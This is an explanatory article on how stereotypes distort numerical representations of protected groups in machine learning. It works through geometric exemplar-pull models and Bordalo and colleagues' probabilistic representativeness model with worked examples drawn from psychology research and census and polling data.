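# How stereotypes in training data distort learned representations of protected groups

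## Groups as points in a feature space

A machine-learning system is a program that learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Before it can rank job applications or set a credit limit, each person has to be described by a list of numerical measurements, which the system learns from. Stereotypes can enter at this step. If the numbers make the members of a group look more alike than they are, or more different from everyone else than they are, the system starts from a false picture of the group, even if its calculations are correct. The concern is greatest for protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

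Research on fairness in machine learning has mostly studied the decisions a system makes. In *Fairness in representation*, Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed examining the numerical representations behind those decisions and treating stereotyping as a measurable distortion of them. Their proposal combines elementary geometry with a long line of work in social psychology.

### Distance, centroid and spread

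Suppose an employer gives every applicant two scores out of 100, one for a written test and one for an interview. An applicant who scores 60 on the test and 80 in the interview is the point (60, 80) on a sheet of graph paper. The sheet is a feature space, a set of numerical coordinates in which a system describes each person as a point. If a bank records forty facts about each customer, its feature space has forty dimensions. Nobody can draw that space, but the same arithmetic applies.

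Distance in the space represents dissimilarity. Applicants at (60, 80) and (90, 40) differ by 30 points on the test and 40 in the interview, so by Pythagoras' theorem they are 50 apart. Two more members of the same group are at (70, 50) and (80, 70). The group's centroid, meaning the average position of its members, is (75, 60), where none of the four applicants is. Their spread, meaning their typical distance from the centroid, is about 18, the average of two distances of 25 and two of about 11. Most learning methods rely heavily on such distances. If the applicant at (80, 70) did well in the job, a system trained on that result will tend to favor new applicants whose points are nearby, so anything that moves the points can change the system's decisions.

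Choices that look clerical can change these distances. If the employer had marked the interview out of 10, the applicants at (60, 80) and (90, 40) would be about 30 apart instead of 50, and the interview would barely affect the distance. But the employer chose the two columns, and they have names, so an applicant's lawyer can at least ask about them.

An embedding is a point in a feature space that a model has learned, and it represents a word, text, image or person. During training, the model adjusts the coordinates in many small steps to get better at some task, such as guessing a missing word, and items that play similar parts in the training data end up close together. A single coordinate seldom has a meaning that anyone can state, which makes an embedding hard to question, but the distances between embeddings do carry meaning. For instance, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language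 Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, used BERT, a language model from Google, to turn short texts about people into embeddings, then calculated how similar the texts were.

They did so with cosine similarity, a common measure for comparing embeddings. To calculate it, one multiplies two lists of coordinates entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (their distances from the origin). The result runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin. Applicants at (60, 80) and (90, 40) have a cosine similarity of 0.87, while applicants at (60, 80) and (30, 40) have a cosine similarity of 1. Both pairs are 50 apart, so how similar two people appear depends partly on the measure used.

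### People as they are and people as recorded

Calling a representation distorted means comparing it with something. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides a basis for comparison by distinguishing two spaces. The construct space represents people as they are in the respects that matter for a decision, with distances that correctly capture how similar they are for that purpose. The observed space represents people as the data describe them. An observation process, such as an exam or a police report, maps each person from the construct space to the observed space.

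In their examples, a college may want applicants with grit, roughly perseverance toward a goal, but have only questionnaire answers to measure it. An employer who cares about job knowledge may count years of experience. A recorded feature can be a noisy measure of what the decision-maker wants to know, a blend of several such things, or unrelated to any of them. Other things that matter may never be recorded.

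Friedler and colleagues define the distortion of a mapping as the largest change it makes to the distance between any two people. If two applicants are really 50 apart and the records put them 30 apart, the distortion is at least 20. Random error of this kind can affect anyone, and ordinary statistical methods can handle much of it. Friedler and colleagues use the term "structural bias" only for a process that distorts the relations between groups more than the relations within them. As an example, they cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admission test, work differently for African American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of this group's ability.

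Nobody can inspect the construct space, so every claim about the gap between the two spaces rests on an assumption. Friedler and colleagues set out two:

- "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the data show people as they are. Formally, some mapping from the construct space to the observed space changes no distance by more than a tiny amount.
- The equal-groups assumption ("we're all equal" in the literature) is that groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is close to zero. This is the least average distance over which one would have to move the points of one group to reproduce the other.

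*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) drops the small tolerances from both definitions and applies them to predictions of reoffending. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between the groups even if actual reoffending does not. Someone who takes the data at face value will attribute the difference to how the groups behave, while someone who assumes the groups are equal will attribute it to policing.

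The equal-groups assumption concerns the construct space, while "what you see is what you get" concerns the link between the spaces, so they conflict only where the data show a gap between groups. Both can also be false at once, since groups may really differ and biased records may widen the difference. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of the equal-groups assumption, in which groups may differ today for reasons outside their members' control, which the decision should ignore. A college that rewards achievement to date and one that wants to offset unequal schooling could then agree on every fact about their applicants and still adopt different assumptions. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the important disagreement in fairness research is over these assumptions, rather than over whether to measure fairness for individuals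 or for groups. Whether the equal-groups assumption is justified matters most for attempts to undo a distortion, because they require some idea of what the undistorted group looked like.

### What psychologists mean by a stereotype

In psychology, a stereotype is a person's set of beliefs about a group. Brauer, Judd and Jacquelin (2001) include beliefs about how widely members share the group's typical attributes. They distinguish errors of content, such as overestimating how many members have an attribute, from errors of application, which are relying too heavily on the stereotype when judging an individual member. Psychologists disagree about how the mind represents these beliefs, and the competing accounts suggest different geometries.

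In the prototype account, people keep an abstract summary of a group's typical features, separate from their memories of actual members, and judge newcomers by it. The prototype is a point in a feature space that may not match any real person. In the exemplar account, people store no summary and instead generalize from particular members they remember. Sherman (1996), in *Development and Mental Representation of Stereotypes*, recounts a study in which participants expected a stranger with short hair to be unfriendly because they had earlier met one unfriendly person with short hair. Sherman's own experiments support a mixture of the two accounts. People who knew little about an unfamiliar group relied on the individual members they had encountered. With more experience, they formed an abstract stereotype and retrieved it without recalling those individuals. Stereotypes of well-known groups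 seemed to be abstract already.

The representativeness account bases stereotypes on the contrast between groups. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky the idea that the traits that come to mind first are those more common in a group than in a comparison group, even if they are rare in both. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but red hair is more common among them than elsewhere, so the stereotypical Irish person is red-headed. On this account, a stereotype can change when the comparison group changes, even if the group itself does not.

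A separate body of research examines how much people think the members of a group vary. George Quattrone and Edward Jones published a founding study in 1980. *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) reports that Quattrone and Jones used a simple rating scale that could run from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different". This research found that people tend to see members of groups they do not belong to as more alike than members of their own, which is called the out-group homogeneity effect.

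Brian Mullen and Li-tze Hu pooled earlier studies in *Perceptions of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (1989) and found that the out-group homogeneity effect, the tendency to see other groups as less varied than one's own, was statistically significant but small. When Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) questioned young Americans about each other's ethnic groups, the African American participants showed the effect but the White students did not. Brauer and Er rafiy (2011), who counted more than 200 studies in the field, note that the same person can see the same out-group as more or less varied depending on which ideas are salient at the time.

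Later work considered social status. In Lee and colleagues' summary, members of dominant groups see the out-group as more uniform than their own group, while members of subordinate groups tend to see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one.

The perception that powerful groups are more varied could be a shared illusion, or it could be partly true. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) tested this in two studies, reported in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*. They brought 80 students together in sessions of eight and gave them a sham aptitude test. They then randomly assigned four students in each session to be "judges" and four to be "workers", whose solutions the judges would evaluate. The students introduced themselves, did a task within their group and rated everyone in the session. Other observers later watched the videotapes, and only some of them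 knew which group held the power. If the perceived difference came from holding power, or from knowing who held it, the uninformed observers should have seen no difference between the groups. The results instead supported the idea that members of the powerful groups behaved more variably. Guinote and colleagues had reasoned that power frees people from the norms that constrain everyone else.

A subordinate group's points may cluster tightly because of a stereotype in the data, or because social conditions left its members less room to differ. In the second case, the cluster is tight in the construct space as well. This possibility makes spread harder to use as evidence of stereotyping.

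### Homogenization and exaggeration

Homogenization reduces the differences between members of the same group, while exaggeration inflates the differences between groups. The four applicants show how each can happen without the other. Their centroid is (75, 60), and that of a hypothetical comparison group is (65, 60). If each applicant moves halfway toward their own group's centroid, so that (90, 40) becomes (82.5, 50), their spread falls from 18 to 9 but the centroid doesn't move. The group's average is still correct, but all four individual records are wrong. If each applicant's test score instead rises by 10 points, the centroids are 20 apart instead of 10, but the four applicants differ from one another exactly as much as before.

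The two distortions also seem to vary independently in human judgments. Devos and colleagues report that ratings of how widely a group's members are scattered do not correlate with ratings of how well the stereotype fits the group. There is still reason to expect the distortions to occur together. Taylor, Fiske and colleagues (1978), in *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping*, hypothesized that sorting others by race and sex leads people to play down differences within each category and play up differences between categories.

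Bavaud (2010), in *Stereotype bias*, found a mathematical link between shrinking a group's spread and moving its centroid. He looked for the point from which a group appears as uniform as possible relative to the whole population. Unless the group's members are all identical, this point lies beyond the group's centroid, on the side facing away from the population's centroid, so it is a caricature of the group. Bavaud tried this on the votes that 435 members of the US Congress cast on 16 issues in 1984. By his formula, the caricature Republican is about 40% farther from the center of the whole Congress than the average Republican was. (He filled in missing votes with the average of the member's own party, a routine step that itself makes party colleagues look slightly more alike.) Bavaud leaves it to social psychologists to decide how far the parallel with human stereotypes holds. The exemplar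 model of Abbasi and colleagues pulls every member of a group toward one example, which always shrinks the group's spread and also moves its centroid unless the example is already there.

### Truth, flattery and harm

Bordalo and colleagues note that stereotypes can be flattering, such as "Asians are good at math", or roughly accurate, such as "the Dutch are tall". In their model, a stereotype often exaggerates a real difference between groups. The evidence on accuracy is mixed, and they quote the psychologist David Schneider's summary that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". Many studies found beliefs about race and gender roughly right, while others found that people overstate or understate the real differences. Beliefs about age and political groups tend more clearly toward exaggeration.

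An accurate description of a group can still be wrong about its members. If a group's average on a math test is 75, a system that treats every member as close to 75 misdescribes both the member who scored 50, whom the error helps, and the member who scored 95, whom it harms. Economists study a similar practice called statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot measure an applicant's productivity well relies on the average for the applicant's group. Abbasi and colleagues point out that economists in this field regard stereotyping as a rational response to poor information about individuals, whereas they themselves regard it as a choice of representation that can distort outcomes.

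The harm can be allocative or representational. Allocative harm comes from how goods or decisions are distributed, such as a lost job or a refused loan. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted. Abbasi and colleagues credit the AI researcher Kate Crawford with directing attention to representational harm in a 2017 talk. One of her examples was the depiction of Black people as inherently more criminal, which is a harm whether or not an employer ever acts on it. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) describes an applicant whom an algorithm wrongly labels a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The applicant loses nothing material but may come to think less of themselves because of the label.

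Of the papers that Chien and Danks surveyed, 17 discussed stereotyping, more than twice as many as discussed any other type of representational harm. But Chien and Danks do not regard every unflattering association as a wrong. A record that shows less-educated people as worse credit risks may describe the economy correctly and help governments design better policy. Deleting the association could do damage if lenders then approved loans for people without the support they would need to repay them.

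## The geometric model: pulling members toward one example

In the exemplar account of stereotypes, people judge a group by a particular member they remember. Abbasi and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. They pick one member of the group as the exemplar and move every other member part of the way toward that person:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

Here p is a member's true position in the feature space, c is the exemplar's position, and p′ is the member's position in the data. Each member moves in a straight line from p toward c, and the pull strength α is the fraction of that distance they cover. At α = 0 nobody moves, and at α = 1 every member has the exemplar's coordinates. People outside the group stay where they are. In the terms of Friedler and colleagues, p belongs to the construct space and p′ to the observed space. Abbasi and colleagues use α to measure how much stereotyping has taken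 place.

### Four applicants at half strength

The formula applies to each coordinate separately. If an applicant scored 60 on the test, the exemplar scored 90 and α is 0.5, the recorded score is half of 60 plus half of 90, which is 75. The table shows the results for the four applicants from the employer example, with the applicant at (90, 40) as the exemplar. The last column shows a variant in which only the test score moves.

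| | True position | Both scores move | Only the test score moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | (60, 80) | (75, 60) | (75, 80) |
| Second applicant | (70, 50) | (80, 45) | (80, 50) |
| Third applicant | (80, 70) | (85, 55) | (85, 70) |
| Exemplar | (90, 40) | (90, 40) | (90, 40) |
| Centroid | (75, 60) | (82.5, 50) | (82.5, 60) |

When both scores move, the applicant at (60, 80) moves 25 points, while the one at (70, 50) moves 11. Each person's displacement is α times their distance from the exemplar, so the members who least resemble the exemplar have the least accurate records. The errors also go in both directions, as the applicant at (60, 80) gains 15 points on the test and loses 20 in the interview.

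To see what happens to distances, take two members, p and q, and subtract one recorded position from the other. The term αc appears in both and cancels, which leaves

p′ − q′ = (1 − α)(p − q)

Every distance within the group is multiplied by 1 − α, whoever the exemplar is. At α = 0.5, the applicants at (60, 80) and (90, 40), who were 50 apart, are now 25 apart, and the group's spread falls from 18 to 9. Its variance, meaning the average squared distance from the centroid, is multiplied by the square of that factor and falls from 375 to about 94. The same pull therefore produces a larger percentage drop in studies that report variance than in studies that report distance. At α = 0.3, distances fall by 30% and variance by 51%.

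Since all the distances shrink in the same proportion, the group becomes a smaller copy of itself. Each member keeps the same nearest neighbor within the group, and the correlation between test and interview scores stays the same, so an auditor who looked only at such patterns inside the group would not detect the distortion.

Comparisons with outsiders do change. Suppose an applicant from another group also scored 60 on the test and 80 in the interview. The two applicants had identical scores, but their records are now 25 points apart. If the employer adds up the two scores, the applicant at (80, 70) has a recorded total of 140 instead of 150, and so loses to an outsider with 145.

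Like the individual members, the centroid moves a fraction α of the way toward the exemplar. Whether this drives the groups apart depends on who the exemplar is. The comparison group's centroid is (65, 60), originally 10 points from the four applicants' centroid. With (90, 40) as the exemplar, the gap doubles to about 20. With (70, 50), it narrows slightly, to 9. The gap can widen only if the exemplar is farther from the other group's centroid than the group's own centroid was. With either exemplar, the groups look more distinct relative to the variation among the four applicants. Even the narrower gap is as large as the group's new spread, whereas the original gap was only a little over half the original spread.

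### A pull on some features only

People rarely generalize everything about an exemplar. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of an observer who credits all Asian people with one person's aptitude for math, but not with that person's skill at sports or crafts. Their second version of the formula therefore moves only the k stereotyped features, out of d in total, by the fraction α and leaves the other d − k at their true values.

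This version does change the group's shape: in the last column of the table, the test scores bunch together while the interview scores stay as spread out as before. The applicant at (80, 70) was originally about 22 points from both the applicant at (60, 80) and the one at (70, 50), but after the test scores move, the distances are about 14 and 21. The two are no longer equally similar to this applicant, even though the interview scores, which now account for most of the difference, are all correct.

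Abbasi and colleagues also give a more general form of both versions, in which the observer multiplies each member's coordinates by a matrix A and adds a fixed vector B. For the basic pull, A multiplies every coordinate by 1 − α and B is αc. The general form can also describe distortions that neither version covers, such as a strong pull on one feature and a weak pull on another.

### Reversing the pull

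As long as α is below 1, the pull destroys no information. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (p′ − αc) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 and the exemplar at (90, 40), the record (75, 60) becomes ((75 − 45)/0.5, (60 − 20)/0.5) = (60, 80), the original value. At α = 1, the denominator is zero and all members have identical records.

The calculation requires knowing the pull strength, the exemplar, and who belongs to the group. If group membership is unknown, the record (75, 60) could describe a member whose true scores are 60 and 80 or a nonmember whose true scores are 75 and 60. Designers who delete the column for race or sex, perhaps to prevent discrimination, may therefore be unable to correct this error.

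A wrong exemplar and a wrong α cause different errors. If someone corrects the records with the right α but takes the applicant at (80, 70) for the exemplar, all four corrected records are 10 points too high on the test and 30 points too low in the interview, so the distances between the applicants are right but the group's position is wrong. If someone uses the right exemplar but guesses that α is 0.4, the group's spread comes out as 15 instead of 18, and its centroid is also wrong.

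The correction also magnifies small errors in the records, because it divides them by 1 − α. If the employer rounds the recorded scores to whole numbers, a rounding error of half a point becomes one point at α = 0.5 and five points at α = 0.9. So even when a strong pull is mathematically reversible, the recovered scores can be too inaccurate to be useful.

The records alone are not enough to determine α. Four applicants with a spread of 9 may have been more varied before a pull of 0.5, or they may always have been that similar. Estimating the pull requires an assumption about what the group looked like before, and Abbasi and colleagues use the equal-groups assumption.

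### Where the shared point lies

The exemplar's position determines where a group moves, but not how much it shrinks. The formula doesn't specify which member is the exemplar; c can be any of them.

In real life, the choice of example can be close to arbitrary. *The First-Member Heuristic* (Steinmetz, Toure-Tillery and Fishbach, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,929 participants on how people generalize from one member of a group to the rest. In one, participants learned that one of seven college gymnasts had performed well. They expected more of the other six if that gymnast had gone first than if the gymnast had gone in the middle or last, although the order meant nothing. The effect was weaker for groups that people saw as varied. These results support the idea that a single person can stand for a whole group, but they don't test the formula, because the participants had no other information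 about the people they were judging. The formula describes observers who have information about each member and partly override it.

News coverage may also supply exemplars. In *Extreme Recall*, Sood and Weitzel (2024) asked Americans which politicians first came to mind when they thought of each party. In January 2024, Donald Trump made up 38% of the mentions for the Republicans and Joe Biden 36% of those for the Democrats. They scored politicians from 0 (the most moderate in the party) to 1 (the most extreme), using estimates based on campaign donations. The recalled Republicans averaged 0.84, compared with 0.40 for Republicans in Congress, and the recalled Democrats averaged 0.83, compared with 0.61 for Democrats in Congress. A pull toward such people would make both parties look more extreme than they are. But in a November 2013 survey, the recalled Democrats averaged 0.49, compared with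 0.67 for those in Congress, and the two Republican averages hardly differed. The two surveys drew on different pools of respondents, so the change over time is uncertain, but the 2013 result shows that an exemplar can be more moderate than its group's centroid.

Bavaud reached a more definite answer with his caricature, the point from which a group looks most uniform compared with everyone, which need not be a real person. His calculation uses the dispersion around a point, which is the average squared distance from it. By Huygens' principle, a group's dispersion around any point equals its dispersion around its own centroid plus the squared distance between that centroid and the point. The four applicants have a dispersion of 375 around their centroid. Around (90, 40), which is 25 from the centroid, their dispersion is 375 + 625 = 1,000.

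The relative dispersion of a group, seen from a point a, is a ratio:

δ(a) = (group's dispersion around a) / (whole population's dispersion around a)

A low value means that the group looks uniform compared with the population. Bavaud's first theorem is that, if the group's centroid differs from the population's, exactly one point gives the lowest value (the in-focus) and exactly one gives the highest (the out-focus), and both lie on the straight line through the two centroids. His second theorem is that neither point lies between the centroids. The in-focus, which is the caricature, lies beyond the group's centroid, and the out-focus lies beyond the population's.

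A small step from the group's centroid, away from the population's centroid, lowers the ratio. The group's dispersion is at its minimum at its own centroid, so the step barely raises the numerator. The population's centroid is already some distance away, so the same step raises the denominator noticeably. Farther out, the numerator grows by a larger proportion than the denominator, and the ratio rises. At a great distance it approaches 1, because everyone is about equally far away.

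The in-focus has an exact position. Let D be the squared distance between the two centroids, F the population's dispersion around its own centroid and G the group's around its own. Then the in-focus is t times as far from the population's centroid as the group's centroid is, where

t = (√(b² + 4FD) − b) / 2D, with b = F − G − D

For the congressional votes of 1984, with the Republicans as the group, D is 1.98, F is 3.67 and G is 1.89. These values give b = −0.20 and t = 1.41, which accounts for the caricature Republican's extra 40% or so. Measured from the center of Congress, the Republicans are slightly more dispersed than Congress as a whole, with a ratio of 1.05. The ratio is 0.33 from their own centroid and 0.29 from the in-focus, so the caricature makes them look only a little more uniform than the true average does. The ratio from the out-focus is 1.76.

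Bavaud calls the out-focus an antitype, and his third theorem identifies it as the in-focus of everyone outside the group, which here is the caricature Democrat. The caricature is about twice as far from the center of Congress as the average Democrat was, a much greater exaggeration than the Republicans'. Democrats outnumbered Republicans 267 to 168, which pulled the center toward them and left the average Democrat close to it.

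The formula also implies that more varied groups have more extreme caricatures, if D and F stay the same. This result may depend on Bavaud's choice of a ratio. When he instead subtracted a fraction of the population's dispersion from the group's, the best point still lay beyond the group's centroid for modest fractions, but the group's variation no longer affected how far. The caricature's direction therefore seems to depend less on the choice of formula than its distance does. All of these results use squared distances, and Bavaud notes that other measures would need separate study.

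There is experimental evidence that people remember a group as further from a contrasting group than it was. In *Contrast Categories Elicit Illusory Correlations When Learning Social Groups* (Levering, Mross and colleagues, 2023), 147 students learned to sort profile cards of fictional students into two residence halls. Each card gave an academic, an athletic and a social score from 0 to 10, and only one of the three distinguished the halls. One hall, Mydro, was the same for everyone and averaged 5.00 on that score. The other hall averaged 1.8 for some participants and 8.2 for the rest. Afterwards, participants recalled Mydro's average as 5.80 if the other hall had averaged 1.8, and as 4.27 if it had averaged 8.2.

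Bavaud's formula predicts the size of the shift less well. Applied to the decisive score alone, it predicts an answer of about 5.25 for the first group, so the students exaggerated about three times as much as predicted. With all three scores included, it predicts about 7.9, which is far too large a shift. Bavaud never offered the formula as a forecast of what people remember, and its predictions depend heavily on which features are included.

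The experiment also raises a difficulty for the feature-limited pull. Both halls had an average social score of 5.00. Yet when the academic score was the decisive one, participants who had seen Mydro as the more academic hall recalled its social average as 4.11, while those who had seen it as the less academic hall recalled 6.92. They apparently assumed that studious people are less sociable. An earlier study, *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* (Davis and Love, 2010), had found a shift only in the features that set the categories apart, but Levering and colleagues point out that those features had no strong prior associations for people. When people believe two traits are related, a stereotype about one may also distort their memory of the other, and a model that keeps the second trait at its true value will miss this.

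Bavaud's point can replace c in the pull formula. It would then be a prototype rather than an exemplar, because it need not match any member. At α = 0.5, the pull would both halve the distances between Republicans (homogenization) and move their centroid about 21% farther from the original center of Congress (exaggeration).

### Several exemplars and unequal pulls

Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge their model's main simplifications. It uses a single exemplar for each group, although psychologists who favor the exemplar account think a group can have many and that the situation determines which one comes to mind. It also applies the same α to everyone.

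The first simplification, using a single exemplar, is less restrictive than it seems. Moving every member toward two exemplars at once, with fixed weights, gives the same result as moving them toward the weighted average of the two. With equal weights on (90, 40) and (80, 70), the applicants move toward (85, 55), where there is no applicant. Geometrically, several exemplars blended in this way are a prototype, so data of this kind could not settle the psychologists' dispute over whether people use exemplars or prototypes.

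The group's spread can grow if each member moves toward whichever exemplar they resemble most. Suppose the exemplars are the applicants at (60, 80) and (90, 40). At α = 0.5, the applicant at (80, 70) moves to (70, 75) and the one at (70, 50) moves to (80, 45). Each is now much closer to their own exemplar, but the distance between them has grown from about 22 points to 32. The group has split into two stereotyped subgroups while its overall spread has risen from 18 to 20, so anyone who measured only the spread would miss the stereotyping.

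Uniform shrinkage and easy reversal both depend on α being the same for everyone. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the pull may be weaker for some people, such as celebrities, or may vary with a member's distance from the exemplar. For example, an exemplar might score 90 on the test and two members 80 and 70. If α is 0.8 for the nearer member and 0.2 for the other, their records become 88 and 74, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 14. If α is instead 0.2 for the nearer member and 0.6 for the other, both records become 82, and nobody could tell the two members apart from their records, even though neither was pulled all the way to the exemplar.

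People may not distort groups in this way. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had validated their exemplar model on human subjects, whereas experiments had supported the representativeness model of Bordalo and colleagues. A direct test of the exemplar model would give people full information about each member of a group, make one member memorable, and check whether their judgments of all the others shift toward that person by a similar fraction.

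Later work has taken up related ideas without testing that formula. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) places a racial prototype in a feature space and gives each combination of features a weight that falls exponentially with its squared distance from the prototype. Atypical combinations therefore get little weight, but no one's position changes. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a "centroid pull" for language models. It compares how far a model's answers on behalf of a person are from the typical answers of that person's group with how far the person's own answers are from those typical answers.

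## The probabilistic model: overweighting what sets a group apart

The model of Bordalo and colleagues expresses the representativeness account of stereotypes mathematically. It changes how common an observer believes each trait to be in a group, whereas the pull formula changes each person's position.

### Representativeness

The model starts from a ratio of two frequencies, which Bordalo and colleagues call the representativeness of a trait t:

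R(t) = (share of the group with trait t) / (share of the comparison group with trait t)

A value of 1 means the trait is equally common in both groups. Since only the ratio matters, a rare trait can be highly representative even when the difference between the groups is small. If 2% of a group and 1% of the comparison group have a trait, it is as representative as one that 80% and 40% have.

Bordalo and colleagues' main example is the stereotype that people in Florida are old. They took the age figures in the table below from the 2010 US census. Residents aged 65 and over made up the smallest of the four age brackets in Florida, at about 17%, but Florida differed most from the country as a whole in that bracket.

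| Age | Florida | United States | Representativeness | Believed share, ρ = 1 | Believed share, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 26.6% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 26.6% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 28.9% |

The last two columns follow from a formula for the observer's beliefs. If p(t) is the true share of the group with trait t, the believed share is

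p′(t) = p(t) R(t)^ρ / Σ p(s) R(s)^ρ

The numerator is the true share multiplied by the representativeness raised to the power ρ. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the traits, so the believed shares sum to 1. The exponent ρ measures the strength of the stereotype, as α does in the pull formula. When ρ = 0, beliefs are correct. Unlike α, ρ has no upper limit, and as it grows, the believed share of the most representative trait approaches 100%. In the Florida example, an observer with ρ = 2 already believes that the over-65s are the largest age bracket.

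The exponent is one of several weighting rules that Bordalo and colleagues consider, and most of their results hold for any rule that favors representative traits. Under another rule, the observer forgets all but the few most representative traits and remembers those in their true relative proportions. Someone who remembered only the most representative age bracket would believe that everyone in Florida is over 65.

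Bordalo and colleagues explain the error by arguing that people substitute one question for another. When asked what hair color Irish people have, they think of the hair color that distinguishes the Irish, and their estimate stays too close to it. This differs from confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. Because the Irish are such a small part of the world's population, that confusion would make people underestimate how many Irish people have red hair.

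### Exaggeration with and without homogenization

Suppose that 50% of a group walk to work, 30% drive and 20% cycle, while in a comparison group 50% walk, 40% drive and 10% cycle. Representativeness is 1 for walking, 0.75 for driving and 2 for cycling. At ρ = 1 the three numerators are 0.5, 0.225 and 0.4, which add up to 1.125, so the observer believes that 0.4/1.125, or about 36%, of the group cycle.

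| | Walk | Drive | Cycle | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares (ρ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Beliefs at ρ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| Beliefs at ρ = 2 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.37 |
| Beliefs at ρ = 3 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

Entropy measures how evenly a group is spread over the possible traits. It is 0 if everyone has the same trait and, with three traits, reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits if a third of the group has each one. Here entropy rises slightly and then falls as the extra weight on cycling grows. Cycling is the rarest trait in the group, so a little extra weight evens out the shares, but a lot makes cyclists the majority.

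At ρ = 1, the observer exaggerates the difference between the groups (26 percentage points more cyclists, instead of 10) but sees the group as slightly more varied than it is. At ρ = 2, the observer both exaggerates the difference and homogenizes the group. An auditor who looked only for lost variety would miss the weaker distortion at ρ = 1.

The exponent formula and the forgetting rule also give different results for traits on a numerical scale. If the test scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the exponent formula shifts a group's curve away from the other by ρ times the gap between the averages, without changing its width. If the group truly averages 75, the other group averages 65, and ρ = 1, the observer exaggerates the group's average to 85. Under the forgetting rule, the group would also look more uniform than it is, because the observer forgets one end of the curve.

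If the groups differ in how varied they are, the model exaggerates that difference too. Suppose two groups have the same average but standard deviations, a common measure of spread, of 8 and 10. At ρ = 1, the observer believes the standard deviations are about 7 and 15. Bordalo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for groups that share an average, and suggest that people may see immigrants to the United States as either unskilled or very skilled. A uniform pull toward an exemplar could not produce this effect, because it always shrinks a group's spread. Guinote and colleagues found that members of powerful groups behaved more variably. If subordinate groups really are a little more uniform, the model's observer would see them as much more uniform.

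### Similar groups and changing comparisons

Bordalo and colleagues argue that stereotypes mislead most when groups are similar. If a set of traits has the same order in two groups, from most to least common, then both groups have the same most common trait. But the trait that is most representative of one group is the least representative of the other, so the most common trait cannot be the most representative of both. At least one group is therefore stereotyped by a less common trait. If the order is reversed between the groups, each group's most common trait is also its most representative, and the stereotype is a fair guess, as in their example of the belief that Swedes are blond.

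An opinion poll in their online appendix shows both outcomes. In 2012, Gallup asked Americans about human origins. The most common answer in both parties was that God created humans in their present form, chosen by 58% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats. It was also the most representative answer for Republicans. For Democrats, the most representative answer was that humans evolved without God's involvement. Democrats were nearly four times as likely as Republicans to choose it, but only 19% of them did. At ρ = 1, an observer would believe that 54% of the Democrats who gave one of the poll's three answers held this view.

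A similar pattern may affect beliefs about women and mathematics. On the math section of the 2013 SAT, men averaged 531 points out of 800 and women 499, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. Someone who judges the sexes by the top scores will overstate the difference in averages. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this could help explain experiments in which both sexes underestimated women's ability at simple math tasks.

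With the exponent formula, however, beliefs about similar groups are distorted mainly when the groups differ by a large ratio in a trait that is rare in both. If 10.1% of one group and 10% of the other cycled, the formula would leave beliefs almost unchanged, while an observer who remembered only the most representative trait would conclude that the whole first group cycles.

An observer's beliefs about a group also depend on the comparison group. If the commuters' comparison group had instead been 60% walkers, 20% drivers and 20% cyclists, driving would be the most representative trait, with a ratio of 1.5. At ρ = 1 the observer would believe that 42% of the commuters drive and 19% cycle. The comparison can also determine which feature people notice. The Irish stand out for red hair when compared with other Europeans, but the Scots have a similar share of redheads, so Bordalo and colleagues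 think that a comparison with the Scots would be more likely to produce the stereotype that the Irish are Catholic.

### T-shirts, rectangles and ice cream

To test whether the comparison group affects beliefs, Bordalo and colleagues needed groups that nobody had prior opinions about. In their most refined experiment, 301 participants spent 15 seconds looking at a picture of 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in colored T-shirts. In the control version, each group had 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. In the other version, the girls were the same, but the boys' 12 green shirts were blue, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The role each color played varied between participants, in case some colors were more eye-catching. Participants then answered questions about the shirts and earned money for correct answers.

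In the control version, 35% of answers named the less common color as the most common in a group. When that color was unique to the group, 46% did. On average, participants in the control version thought they had seen 0.54 more shirts of the more common color than of the less common one, when the true difference was one. In the version with unique colors, they thought they had seen 0.72 fewer.

These results support the idea that comparison matters, but they don't fit the exponent formula. No boy wore green in the second version, so the representativeness of green for the girls was infinite. Even with a tiny ρ, the formula predicts that participants would believe all the girls wore green, but the actual shift was about one shirt. An extension in the online appendix would avoid the infinite ratio by adding a constant to its denominator. The constant also favors common traits over rare ones.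 Bordalo and colleagues introduced the extension to explain why people picturing a typical Democrat might think of a professor but not a professor of comparative literature.

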